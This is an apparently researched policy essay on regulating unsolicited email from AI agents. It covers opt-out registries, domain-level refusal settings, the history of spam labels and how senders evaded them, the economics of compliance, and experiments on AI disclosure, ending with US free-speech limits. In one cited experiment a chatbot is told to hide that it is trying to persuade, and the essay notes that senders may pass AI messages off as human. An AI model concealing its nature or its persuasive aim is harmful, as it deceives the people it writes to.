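The leak may matter less for business addresses than it did in 2004. An AI agent can find a professor's address on a university website, so a registry adds little except confirmation that the professor reads the mail. But someone who has kept a private address off the internet would take a real risk by registering it.

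Authentication helps enforcement more with some senders than with others. An agent platform that writes from its own domain, like a telemarketer in 2004, has a name, customers and a reputation to lose, and the regulator can ask it which operator ran the agent. A registry, like opt-in, could therefore work reasonably well for known platforms, but it would barely affect anonymous senders, who can authenticate a new domain each week.

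### A list of people who refuse AI outreach

A "no AI outreach" list could follow the Do Not Call model. People would register their email addresses, and platforms would check the list before an agent sent its first unsolicited message. The rule would need to stop operators from using the list to confirm that addresses are valid.

One option is to let the platform, but not the agent or its operator, check whether an address is registered. If an agent writes to a registered address, the platform silently drops the message, so the operator can't tell this from an ordinary lack of reply. This borrows the FTC's forwarding model, but each platform handles only its own agents' mail, so a failure at one platform doesn't disrupt everyone else's email.

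The platform could still leak the list, and a spammer could set up a platform to gain access. The registry would need Michigan's identity checks and Utah's limits on unusual searches, and it should apply the limits to everyone. Operators would also pay for messages that nobody receives. A platform could tell them how many messages it had dropped, but only in large totals, because an operator whose agent sent one email could otherwise learn that it was dropped and know that the address was on the list.

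At Michigan's price, a platform whose agents write to 100,000 addresses a day would pay $700 a day. Registrations for abandoned addresses would add to the work. The Direct Marketing Association estimated in 2004 that people abandoned 32% of email addresses each year. At that rate, about 46% of the addresses on the list would still be in use after two years. The registry could ask people to renew each year and delete the addresses of those who don't respond.

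An operator who doesn't use a platform could ignore the list. Regulators could look for such operators by registering test addresses and publishing them on websites where agents search for contacts. Unlike the secret addresses that companies proposed in 2004, these would be easy to find, because they would be meant to catch senders who don't check the list. An AI message to a test address would be evidence of a violation, though the regulator would still have to identify the sender.

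### A setting that a domain publishes

The other design needs no central list. Some of the people the FTC interviewed in 2004 suggested that domain owners could publish their refusal in the Domain Name System (DNS), which sending servers already consult. A university could add a short DNS record refusing unsolicited messages from AI agents, and platforms would have to check for it before sending.

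This would reveal the university's policy but no individual addresses. Domain owners could add the line for free, and a platform would need to look up each domain only once a day, however many people its agents wrote to there. Utah already lets schools register whole domains, though through its central registry.

The main drawback is that one setting covers everyone at the domain. A university might refuse AI outreach while one of its philosophers wants to hear from agents. A large public mail provider would be choosing for millions of people. Publishing each person's preference would bring back the leak. A better solution is to let the domain publish a third answer, "depends on the recipient". The platform would then send the message with a machine-readable mark, and the mail provider would apply the recipient's private setting.

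A domain's owner can also block mail from senders who ignore the setting. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the University of Texas's policy against unsolicited commercial email. But the FTC's objection to the domain model still applies. Dishonest senders ignored such policies in 2004, and publishing them in a new place wouldn't change that. The law needs to require platforms to check the setting and penalize those that don't. Platforms should keep a dated record of each check, because a domain's owner can change the setting later.

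Like a ban on AI outreach, both designs give senders a reason to pass AI messages off as human. This is less of a problem if the platform adds the disclosure automatically and the operator can't remove it. For other senders, the signal should also let people refuse all unsolicited bulk email, whether a person or an AI writes it.

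## Mandatory labels and senders' incentives to use them

A label marks a message but doesn't stop anyone from sending it, as a registry or a domain setting can. Several governments required labels on advertising between 1998 and 2004. Few senders complied, and AI senders could have the same reasons not to identify themselves.

### "ADV" in the American states

Twenty American states passed laws that required a label on some or all commercial email, usually "ADV:" at the start of the subject line or "ADV:ADLT" for adult material. According to the FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), 14 of them passed theirs in 2003, and CAN-SPAM overrode the state labels on 1 January 2004, so most of these laws had little time to work.

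The best count of labels comes from the FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003), which found "ADV" in the subject line of only 2% of the about 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails that staff read. Members of the public had forwarded roughly 450 of the emails, another 450 had reached undercover accounts, and 100 came from FTC employees' inboxes. Most dated from the second half of 2002.

That isn't quite a compliance rate, because most of the messages probably went to people in states with no label law. By the FTC's count, five states had such laws in force when the study came out, and only about 5% of Americans lived in them. The count seems to leave out California, which required a label on adult email from 1998, according to the FTC's *Label for Email Messages Containing Sexually Oriented Material* (2004), but adding it would still leave most Americans in states without a label law. Still, an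 email address doesn't show where its owner lives, so a bulk sender who wanted to obey the Kansas law had little choice but to label everything, and hardly any did.

Filtering doesn't explain the low figure either. If mail providers had deleted labelled messages on arrival, few would have reached the sample. But many providers told the FTC that they had ignored the label, and only one, United Online, confirmed using it to filter.

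Britain's looser rule required unsolicited advertising to be clearly identifiable on arrival, for example by an "ADV:" prefix. A parliamentary group found in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country broke this rule, even when the senders otherwise considered themselves law-abiding.

### Altered labels in Korea and rising spam in Japan

In 2001, South Korea required a label, the Korean equivalent of "ADV". *Anti-spam regulations in Korea* (Chung, 2003) reports that many senders responded with forms such as "A*D*V" and "A~D~V". A person can read these, but a filter that looks for the exact label misses them. The communications ministry banned irregular forms in 2002 and added a second label for adult content. Spam still didn't fall, so in December 2002 the National Assembly doubled the maximum fine to 10 million won, then about $8,000. The revised law also required an "@" sign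 in the subject line, but the FTC knew of no study of whether that helped.

The senders who altered the label apparently wanted to be able to say they had complied with the law without letting filters catch their messages. A sender who didn't care about the law would have left the label out.

Japan's labeling requirement took effect in July 2002. The label consisted of five characters meaning "unsolicited advertisement" plus a reference mark, and it had to come at the start of the subject line, as a slide from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications shows. Computerworld reported that one of the two laws requiring the label allowed fines of up to ¥300 million for companies.

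Surveys by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry found that recipients of spam on personal computers got an average of 13.0 messages a week in November 2001 and 35.7 in February 2005. On mobile phones, the average fell from 14.1 to between five and six. The same mandatory label applied to both, so it probably explains neither trend. One of the 2002 laws also let phone companies refuse mail sent to random addresses, which may have helped reduce spam on phones.

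Senders risked little by breaking the rule, since the government issued fewer than one order a year on average and most spammers were hard to find. When the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications examined 1,523 spam messages from January 2005, at least 94% had false sender information.

### The label for sexually explicit email

CAN-SPAM replaced the state labels with a single national one, which applies to commercial email containing sexually explicit material. Since May 2004, the subject line of such a message has had to begin with "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT: ". The part visible on opening the message may not contain sexual material. Messages to people who agreed beforehand to receive them are exempt. The rule, *16 C.F.R. § 316.4*, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in October 2024.

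The FTC designed this label with the foreign evasions in mind. The label must use ASCII, a basic set of 128 characters, so a lookalike letter from another alphabet doesn't count. Its hyphen helps filters distinguish labeled emails from ordinary ones that discuss sexually explicit content. The FTC shortened the label from 27 characters in the first draft to 19 because mail programs often show only part of a subject line. Replying or forwarding still puts "Re:" or "Fw:" in front of the label, which can defeat a filter that checks only the first characters. The FTC decided that whoever replied or forwarded should delete the prefix, but few people are likely to do so.

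Compliance with the label for sexually explicit email was better than with "ADV" but still poor. Nine of 44 sexually explicit advertisements that reached five email accounts in June 2004 carried the label. In a smaller sample from the autumn of 2006, one of nine did. Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* (2004) mentions a study from the rule's first week, which found that many senders used the required phrase or a misspelling of it but ignored other requirements, such as the ban on false sender addresses.

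The FTC punished some violations. In July 2005 it charged seven companies that had paid affiliates to bring visitors to their websites. The affiliates had sent the emails, but the FTC argued that paying them made the companies liable. A later $413,000 settlement with a company called Cyberheat brought the total penalties to more than $1.6 million, according to the FTC. The agency could collect this money because the companies were known businesses, even though the affiliates might have been hard to find.

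### The FTC's case against a general label

Congress also asked the FTC to plan a label for all commercial email or explain its objections. The agency interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations and ordered nine large mail providers to supply data. It recommended against a label in June 2005.

Its central argument was that a label would lead filters to block the wrong senders. Law-abiding companies would add "ADV" and have their messages removed, while fraudulent senders would omit the label and reach the inbox. Readers might then be unsure whether a missing label meant a message was trustworthy.

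The FTC also thought spam filters no longer needed help from labels. AOL said its customers had reported 75% less spam in their inboxes in 2004, and Microsoft said its filter blocked 95% of the spam sent to Hotmail. These were the companies' own figures, but filters had clearly improved. Labels also would not help investigators find the senders.

Consumer groups mostly accepted that criminals would ignore a label, but wanted one anyway. Consumer Action argued that a label would help people identify many messages they would rather not receive, and would separate honest marketers from bad ones. If people could recognise an honest marketer, they might feel safer using its opt-out link. The Consumer Federation of America had wanted an opt-in rule and, after Congress rejected that, saw the label as the least Congress could do.

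The FTC's commissioners voted 4–1 to submit the report. Jon Leibowitz dissented, arguing that his colleagues had answered the wrong question. The report uses "spam" more narrowly than usual, to mean only fraudulent, deceptive or misleading email, and judges the label largely by its effect on such email. Leibowitz argued that Congress had intended the label as a convenience for people who didn't want advertising even from honest companies. He cited a survey in which 82% of respondents considered unsolicited bulk email from legitimate businesses to be spam, and pointed out that legitimate marketers had opposed the label because they feared that nobody would read labelled email. These marketers' messages would also make up a growing share of the remaining email as filters removed more of the fraud.

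Pamela Jones Harbour, another commissioner, agreed with much of this but voted with the majority because consumers already had adequate filters.

Leibowitz seems right about the purpose of the label. If people don't want a shop's unsolicited advertisements, the label hasn't failed when a filter uses it to remove them. Leibowitz was less convincing in arguing that because providers had ignored the state labels, they wouldn't filter on a national one. Providers gained almost nothing by checking for "ADV" when 2% of messages carried it, but they would have had much more reason to check for a label that appeared on most honest advertising.

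The majority's argument also had a weak point in its assumption that honest companies would comply. Its own British evidence suggests that many wouldn't, at least under a vague rule that nobody enforced.

### When it pays to label

A simple model explains most of these results. Suppose that a sender cares only about money. It will label its messages if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > sales lost because of the label

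Suppose a sender emails one million people and makes one $50 sale per 10,000 messages, earning $5,000. If the label loses 60% of those sales because of how filters and readers respond to it, labelling costs the sender $3,000. A $50,000 fine outweighs that loss only if the chance of paying it is above 6%.

The threshold changes with the share of sales lost and with how much money the regulator can actually collect.

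| Sales lost because of the label | Chance needed with a $50,000 fine | Chance needed if the sender can pay only $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% ($500) | 1% | 5% |
| 60% ($3,000) | 6% | 30% |
| 90% ($4,500) | 9% | 45% |

An established retailer that omits a required label is likely to be penalized because it is easy to find, and the penalty is large because it has a reputation to lose. A spammer who forges headers has only a tiny chance of being penalized. A labelling rule also adds little to the penalty for someone already breaking other rules. If an investigator catches the spammer, the fine for forged headers is due anyway, and the missing label might add only $5,000. Labelling would then make sense for the spammer only if the expected chance of having to pay was at least 60%.

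The American figures suggest that senders saw very little risk of being punished for omitting the label. Few providers filtered on "ADV", so including it probably cost senders fewer sales than it would have under a widely used standard, but they still left it out. Once most advertisers comply, providers have more reason to filter on the label. Labeling then costs each advertiser more sales, which gives them a stronger reason to stop.

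Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Stanford, wanted to raise the chance of a penalty. His eWeek column *A Bounty on Spammers* (2002) proposed requiring an "[ADV:]" label and making any spammer who left it out pay $10,000 to the first person to track them down. In the example above, $10,000 would deter the sender only if the chance of paying was above 30%. Lessig expected tens of thousands of skilled volunteers to make that possible, because spammers who want money have to give buyers a way to pay, and investigators can use it to trace them.

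Representative Zoe Lofgren put a version of this into a 2003 bill, which offered the first person to report an offender 20% of the fine. Computerworld reported that Lessig promised to resign if the bill became law and didn't reduce spam. Congress passed CAN-SPAM instead.

A bounty would work less well against some AI outreach because there would be no payment to trace. An agent that sells research has to receive payment, but one that only asks a philosopher about consciousness does not.

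### How an AI disclosure differs

The "ADV" label was mainly a tool for sorting mail, but an AI disclosure can be useful even if nobody uses it to filter messages. For example, a professor who learns that an agent wrote a compliment about a recent paper can discount the compliment and still answer the question that follows. Judging a disclosure rule only by how many messages it keeps out of inboxes would repeat the mistake that Leibowitz saw in the FTC's report.

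Senders still have an incentive to hide the AI, though, because disclosure can reduce the number of replies they get. The loss depends on how readers react and probably varies a great deal between senders. An iLands agent that earns nothing has no sales to lose. But the appearance of personal interest may be most of what persuades people to answer Sloan's 500 "custom" notes, so disclosure could lose their sender most of the replies. The rule is most needed for senders like this one, who would have the strongest reason to hide the AI.

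AI disclosure has a large advantage over the old labels because a platform can build it in. A spammer in 2003 had to choose to add "ADV", whereas an operator whose platform adds a disclosure automatically has to find a way to remove it, and many won't bother. This also moves the decision to the platform, which regulators could easily check by opening an account, running an agent and reading what it sends. If a platform that left out the disclosure had a 90% chance of being fined, a fine of $3,400 would outweigh a loss of $3,000 in sales. The platform might not even bear that loss, because the sales belong to its operators.

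Disclosure by default has limits. A platform could attract customers by leaving the disclosure out, at least until a regulator noticed, and someone who runs an open model on a home computer can delete any instruction to disclose. That person's choice looks much like the one earlier spammers faced about whether to label their email.

The AI rule also has a serious disadvantage in that its violations are harder to detect. Anybody who receives an advertisement without "ADV" can see the violation, which is why legislators in Arizona hoped that their state's label would simplify investigations. But an AI system's email without a disclosure looks exactly like an email from a person. Before a regulator can punish the omission, it has to show that an AI system sent the message, probably from the platform's logs or the sender's approval records.

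If the regulator can prove this in only one case out of five, the 6% chance of a penalty in the example falls to 1.2%, and the fine needed to deter the sender rises from $50,000 to $250,000, which many operators couldn't pay. A rule for AI senders therefore depends on records much more than a rule requiring advertising labels did, and it should penalise failing to keep them as well as failing to disclose.

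Partial compliance could also do more harm with AI than it did with "ADV", so the FTC's worry about what readers would infer from a missing label applies more strongly to AI. An unlabelled advertisement still looks like an advertisement. But if people get used to seeing disclosures on AI messages, they may assume that a message without one comes from a person, which would help the senders who lie.

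### Subject line, first sentence or header field

A disclosure in an email can go in the subject line, the first sentence of the message or a header field that software reads.

A subject-line mark is the only one of these that people reliably see before they open the message, and ordinary mail programs can already filter on it by matching text. But it takes up space, and senders can alter it, as they did in Korea. It can also conflict with other labels. In the United States, the subject line of a sexually explicit email must begin with a 19-character label, so its sender could not also obey an AI rule that required a mark in the same position.

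A label in the first sentence of a message has room for more information, including the operator's name. A filter can search for the label if the law fixes its wording. However, the filter would also catch replies from people, because mail programs often quote the earlier message underneath. If someone answered an agent and copied in a colleague, the colleague's filter might remove the answer.

A header field gives software the clearest signal. Members of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, told the FTC that they opposed subject-line labels, and that if Congress insisted on a label it should go in a separate header. One of them had already written a standard for this. Malamud (2004), in *A No Soliciting Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension*, compares it to a "No Soliciting" sign on a door. It works in four steps:

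1. The sender puts a "Solicitation:" field in the message, with a keyword for the type of content.
2. When the sending server connects, the receiving server lists the types of message that it refuses.
3. The sending server repeats the keyword when it gives the return address.
4. The receiving server accepts or refuses the message for each recipient, before the text arrives.

In one of the standard's examples, the server accepts an adult advertisement for a user called "coupon_clipper" and refuses it for "grumpy_old_boy" before the message itself arrives. A subject line arrives with the rest of the message, so a filter that reads it can hide the email only after the provider has used resources to receive it. An ordinary header field has the same limitation unless both servers support the extra steps.

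The same mechanism could resolve the conflict when a university wants to refuse AI outreach but one of its philosophers welcomes it. A server could avoid revealing who refuses such mail by accepting the message and silently discarding it.

Malamud also rejected a yes-or-no flag, because everyone would have had to agree on one definition of unwanted mail. His design instead lets anyone who owns a domain name define keywords under it, and governments can decide which ones to require. That would suit AI disclosure, since one country might want to label every message an agent sends, while another might want to label only messages whose recipients the agent chose.

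| Placement | When a reader sees it | What a filter can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line | Before opening the message | Match a fixed phrase after the message arrives | Little space, and senders can alter the spelling |
| First sentence | On opening, or in a preview | Search the text for fixed wording | Catches human replies that quote the sentence |
| Header field | Only if the mail program displays it | Match a keyword exactly, and refuse the message before transfer if both servers support this | Doesn't inform readers whose software ignores it |

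If a rule is mainly about honesty, the best combination is a fixed first sentence and a header field, both added by the platform. The sentence lets readers know the message comes from an AI, and the field lets those who don't want AI outreach filter it accurately. A label in the subject line would put off some readers who would otherwise have opened the message and judged it on its content, so honest senders would lose part of their audience. A subject-line label makes more sense if the legislature wants people to be able to delete AI messages unread and accepts that more senders will try to evade the rule.

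The header field should appear on every message that an agent sends, including its replies, because a reply doesn't inherit the header fields of the email it answers. If only the first message were marked, a filter checking a later reply would not find the mark.

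## What the disclosure should say and how recipients respond

A sentence or two at the top of an email has room for more than the fact that an AI sent it. A disclosure could tell the recipient four things:

- that an AI system sent the message
- which person or company is responsible for it
- what the sender wants the recipient to do
- how to reach a person or stop further messages

Most AI disclosure laws require only a label saying that AI is involved, and most experiments have tested only that. These experiments suggest that the label does little to make an argument less persuasive, though sellers and charities that use one can lose many responses. Telling people what an AI system is meant to get them to do seems to affect their opinions much more.

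### Telling people what a chatbot wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared these two kinds of disclosure directly. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each rated a policy, exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The study presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, but each participant saw one of three randomly assigned disclosures.

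| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A notice that they were chatting with an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice made almost no difference, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. People did notice it, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the one with no disclosure, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

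The fuller disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. This disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's effect, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies in the study. Participants who saw it also looked harder for flaws in the arguments and were somewhat more willing to penalise the campaign.

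An ordinary sales email might not produce the same result. The researchers tested the goal, the method and the order to conceal together, and the order to conceal may account for much of the result. Participants also had to spend at least ten seconds on the page with the disclosure and complete two rounds of chat. Someone who gets an unsolicited email can delete it after one line, and the experiment couldn't measure whether a disclosure makes that more likely.

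### AI labels on written arguments

People may react differently when they don't already know that an AI is involved. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some got no information about the author.

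The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 2.0. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label gave many readers new information but had no detectable effect. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which a reader can find convincing whoever presents them. Calling the model an "expert" may also have made its messages more persuasive. Among older participants, however, messages labeled as AI-written were less persuasive than those labeled as human-written.

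A label can lower trust in a text without changing the reader's opinion of what it argues for. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,861 people in the UK, the label made a text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it discussed, but didn't reduce support for that policy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 other experiments in which disclosure lowered trust, even among people who already suspected AI. Studies that measure trust may therefore overestimate how much a label protects people from persuasion.

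### Sales calls and fundraising letters

The best-known evidence that disclosure hurts sales comes from an older experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was equally competent.

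A later experiment found a much smaller loss. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied AI calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing the AI at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech made them more likely to respond, and calls with both the disclosure and these features still did better than the plain voice. A company can therefore obey a disclosure rule and win back the lost responses by making its AI sound more human.

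These two figures lead to very different estimates of how much enforcement a rule needs. If a sender would earn $5,000 without a label and faces a $50,000 fine for omitting it, an 11% fall in sales from disclosure would cost $550, so the sender should comply once the chance of a fine exceeds 1.1%. A 79.7% fall would cost nearly $4,000, which raises that threshold to about 8%.

Current AI sales agents can do well even when they identify themselves. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared Javo, an agent that disclosed in its greeting that it was an AI, with human staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Of the visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. However, Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo. The study also had no group that got Javo without the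 disclosure, so it can't show how the disclosure affected sales. And these visitors had come to the website themselves and chosen to chat, unlike a dental practice that receives an unsolicited sales pitch.

Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site for creative projects, has required creators to disclose their use of AI since August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, estimate that the policy cut the money raised by AI-related projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. They compared AI-related projects with other projects before and after the change, so anything else that turned backers against AI at that time could have contributed. The disclosure also concerned how creators made the product, and someone who would refuse to fund an AI-illustrated book might not mind an AI-written email about a book illustrated by a person.

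Fundraising letters are closer to bulk email. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that letters from people and from AI raised donations by similar amounts, but the gain disappeared when the letter disclosed any AI involvement, even editing. Zhao, Zhou and Chen began another set of experiments with a Facebook appeal. Adding a note that AI had generated its image reduced clicks by about 25%, according to MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. People thought charities using AI were less sincere and cared more about financial targets. In a test with a canvas bag sold for a children's charity, disclosing AI reduced donations when the charity offered the bag but not when a company did.

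Disclosure doesn't always lose money, though. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports that appeals from an openly artificial narrator speaking in the first person did well, possibly because readers suspected that a human narrator asking for money would be biased.

### Why the results differ

The 2019 sales calls and the 2026 policy chats differ in nearly every way that could affect the results, so comparing them can't show which difference made the results differ.

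| | Sales calls, 2019 | Policy chats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI asked for | A purchase | A change of opinion |
| Channel | Voice | Text |
| What people probably assumed without a disclosure | That a person was calling | That they were talking to a chatbot |
| Effect of disclosing the AI | Purchases fell by more than 79.7% | Almost none |

Customers need to trust that a seller understands their needs and will keep its promises, whereas agreeing with an argument about tax mostly requires finding it sound. A customer can also end a sales call as soon as the AI identifies itself, but participants in an experiment usually have to finish. That difference alone could make surveys understate how much disclosure hurts real senders.

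Familiarity with AI probably matters too. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it since. But the newer fundraising results suggest that the penalty may not disappear, particularly when recipients care whether the sender is sincere.

An unsolicited email to the dental practice combines features of both experiments. It is text, but it asks for money or time, and the receptionist will probably assume that a person wrote it. An AI label may therefore reduce replies substantially. The loss is likely to be largest when the email's appeal depends on personal attention, as it does in Sloan's "custom" notes. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers learn less about the sender's moral character from messages labelled as AI-assisted. A label that makes a compliment less effective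 has corrected the false impression that a person took the time to write it, so a legislature shouldn't count the lost replies as harm.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied an AI disclosure in unsolicited bulk email. In the closest study, *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees sent 16,880 work emails, some of which AI had rewritten in a playful or professional tone. Neither tone directly changed how often people opened or answered the emails, but the study didn't vary disclosure.

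An agent platform could fill this gap cheaply. It would need to send about 11,000 emails with each version of the disclosure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reply rate from 2% to 1.5%. A regulator could ask large platforms to run this test on emails they would send anyway, and to report opt-outs and complaints as well as replies.

### Before or after the exchange

Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the AI later reduced the loss of sales, which gives sellers a reason to delay. But a customer who learns about the AI only after deciding to buy can't take it into account.

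Delaying disclosure also carries a risk for the sender. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,500 people's reactions to AI-made public health messages. Disclosing the AI at the outset made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. When people found out afterwards, they lost trust in the organisation. A public health agency therefore has a reason to disclose early, but an agent that will never write to the same person again has no reputation to protect.

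The rule should therefore require disclosure in the first message, as EU law already does, rather than only when somebody asks. Asking is unreliable, since *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that AI models vary substantially in whether they disclose that they are AI. Each reply should also include a short reminder. The chatbot experiment repeated the disclosure in a banner throughout the conversation, so it doesn't show that one notice at the start of a long email thread would have the same effect.

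### Two versions of one email

Suppose a company called Larkfield Software uses an agent on a platform called Oakpost to sell its booking software. With a bare AI label, its email to the dental practice might read:

> An AI agent wrote and sent this email. On your website, you ask new patients to phone during opening hours. Larkfield's $40-a-month booking page lets them choose a time at any hour. Could I show you how it works in a 15-minute call?

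A full disclosure would keep the pitch and replace the first line:

> An AI agent on Oakpost wrote and sent this email for Larkfield Software, which is responsible for it. Larkfield has told the agent to persuade you to book a sales call. To reach a person, phone Dana Reeve on 555-0142. To stop all email from Oakpost agents, reply "stop".
>
> Your website asks new patients to phone during opening hours. Larkfield's booking page lets them choose a time at any hour, and it costs $40 a month. Could I show you how it works in a 15-minute call?

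| Claim | Bare label | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The reader learns that an AI sent the email | Yes, if the reader notices the label | Yes, if the reader notices the disclosure |
| The email becomes less persuasive | Little or no effect in two experiments on opinions | Supported for a chatbot with a hidden aim, doubtful for an open sales pitch |
| Fewer people reply or buy | Likely, but estimates of the loss vary widely | Untested for this wording |
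| The reader knows whom to hold responsible | No | Yes, if the name is true |
| The reader can refuse further email | No | Yes, if the platform honours the request |

The answers about responsibility and refusal follow from the wording and don't depend on an experiment. They are good reasons to require the full version even if it doesn't make the email less persuasive.

Some indirect evidence supports naming a responsible person. In a survey that Give.org reports in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 55% of people said they would be discouraged from giving if no staff member had checked an appeal containing AI images for accuracy. This suggests that people value human responsibility, though they were responding to a hypothetical appeal rather than a real one. The person named should also have real responsibility, so Dana Reeve needs the authority to correct the agent's mistakes.

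Stating the purpose adds little to this email because it openly asks for a sales call. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research showing that disclosure has less effect when people can already see that someone is trying to persuade them. Stating the purpose would be more useful in the iLands emails that opened with remarks on Jeff Sebo's research and only later asked for money or offered paid work. A first line such as "This agent is trying to earn money by selling research" would let the recipient read the praise with that in mind.

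The rule should define purpose as what the sender wants from the recipient, because senders would often prefer to explain why they use AI. In the charity experiments, saying that AI served "to reduce costs and provide more help for children" removed the negative effect of disclosure. The law can allow such a selling point but shouldn't count it as a statement of purpose. A sender can also lie about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which is practical on an agent platform because a regulator can compare the email with the operator's stored instructions.

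It is unclear whether adding detail to a disclosure would further reduce replies to honest senders. On Kickstarter, projects with specific, authentic-sounding disclosures lost less money than those with vague ones, while projects with very upbeat disclosures lost more because backers suspected exaggeration. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a news study in which detailed disclosures about AI use, human oversight and accountability reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred detail. The disclosures also made readers check sources more often.

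The full disclosure is also longer than the pitch, at 49 words to 38, so some readers will skip the disclosure. The law could require messages to identify the AI, the responsible company and the purpose at the top, and allow the phone number and the "stop" instruction at the end, where people already look for them. This would leave 31 words of disclosure before the pitch.

### Side effects on other messages

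Researchers have tested whether AI labels make people trust unlabelled content more, though mostly with images on social media. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that seeing labelled images made German participants consider unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about one-fifth the size of the label's effect on labelled images.

The more serious risk is that readers treat the label as a verdict on whether a message is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. Labels slightly improved their judgments of false claims with AI images, from 82.1% correct to 84.9%. But they also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true ones with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly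 worse at telling true claims from false ones. Labels on text can cause a similar problem. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made correct scientific information less credible and misinformation more credible.

Labels may also make people suspicious of human writers. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed that some profiles were written by people and others by AI. An inbox contains both kinds of writing, so a founder who writes her own emails to 20 dental practices could lose replies because recipients suspect AI.

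None of these studies measured the effects in email, where readers can also judge a message by its sender's address and earlier correspondence. They also did not follow people for months to see whether they stop noticing a daily disclosure. The wording can at least avoid implying that an unlabelled message is safe. "An AI agent wrote and sent this email" states a fact about one message, whereas a badge such as "AI-checked sender" would suggest that somebody had verified the message's content.

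In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no disclosure later remembered seeing an AI label. A regulator checking whether a platform discloses its agents should therefore collect the emails rather than rely on recipients' memories.

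## Free-speech and pre-emption limits in the United States

A rule that requires a company to open its emails with "An AI agent wrote and sent this email" compels speech. The First Amendment limits such rules, whether Congress or a state writes them. A state rule may also be pre-empted by CAN-SPAM, the federal law that overrides most state laws on commercial email.

### When the government can compel a factual statement

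Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to compelled speech.

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
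| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. His advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but left out that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention the costs, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in keeping a fact from customers.

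In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made this test harder to pass. California required licensed pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to tell clients about free or cheap state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described services the clinics didn't offer and abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court also struck down a requirement that unlicensed clinics publish a 29-word notice, in up to 13 languages, that they had no licence. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the notice would have drowned out a two-word billboard such as "Choose Life".

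A one-line AI notice in a sales email should still qualify because it states a fact about the sender's own message, and the sender knows whether it is true. The state would need evidence that people mistake AI emails for human ones, as the staff member at Rascal News did.

People can agree that an AI sent a particular email even if they disagree about whether AI outreach is harmful. This is a response to opponents who might argue that AI is itself controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, but the courts did so because scientists disagreed about the risk the warnings described.

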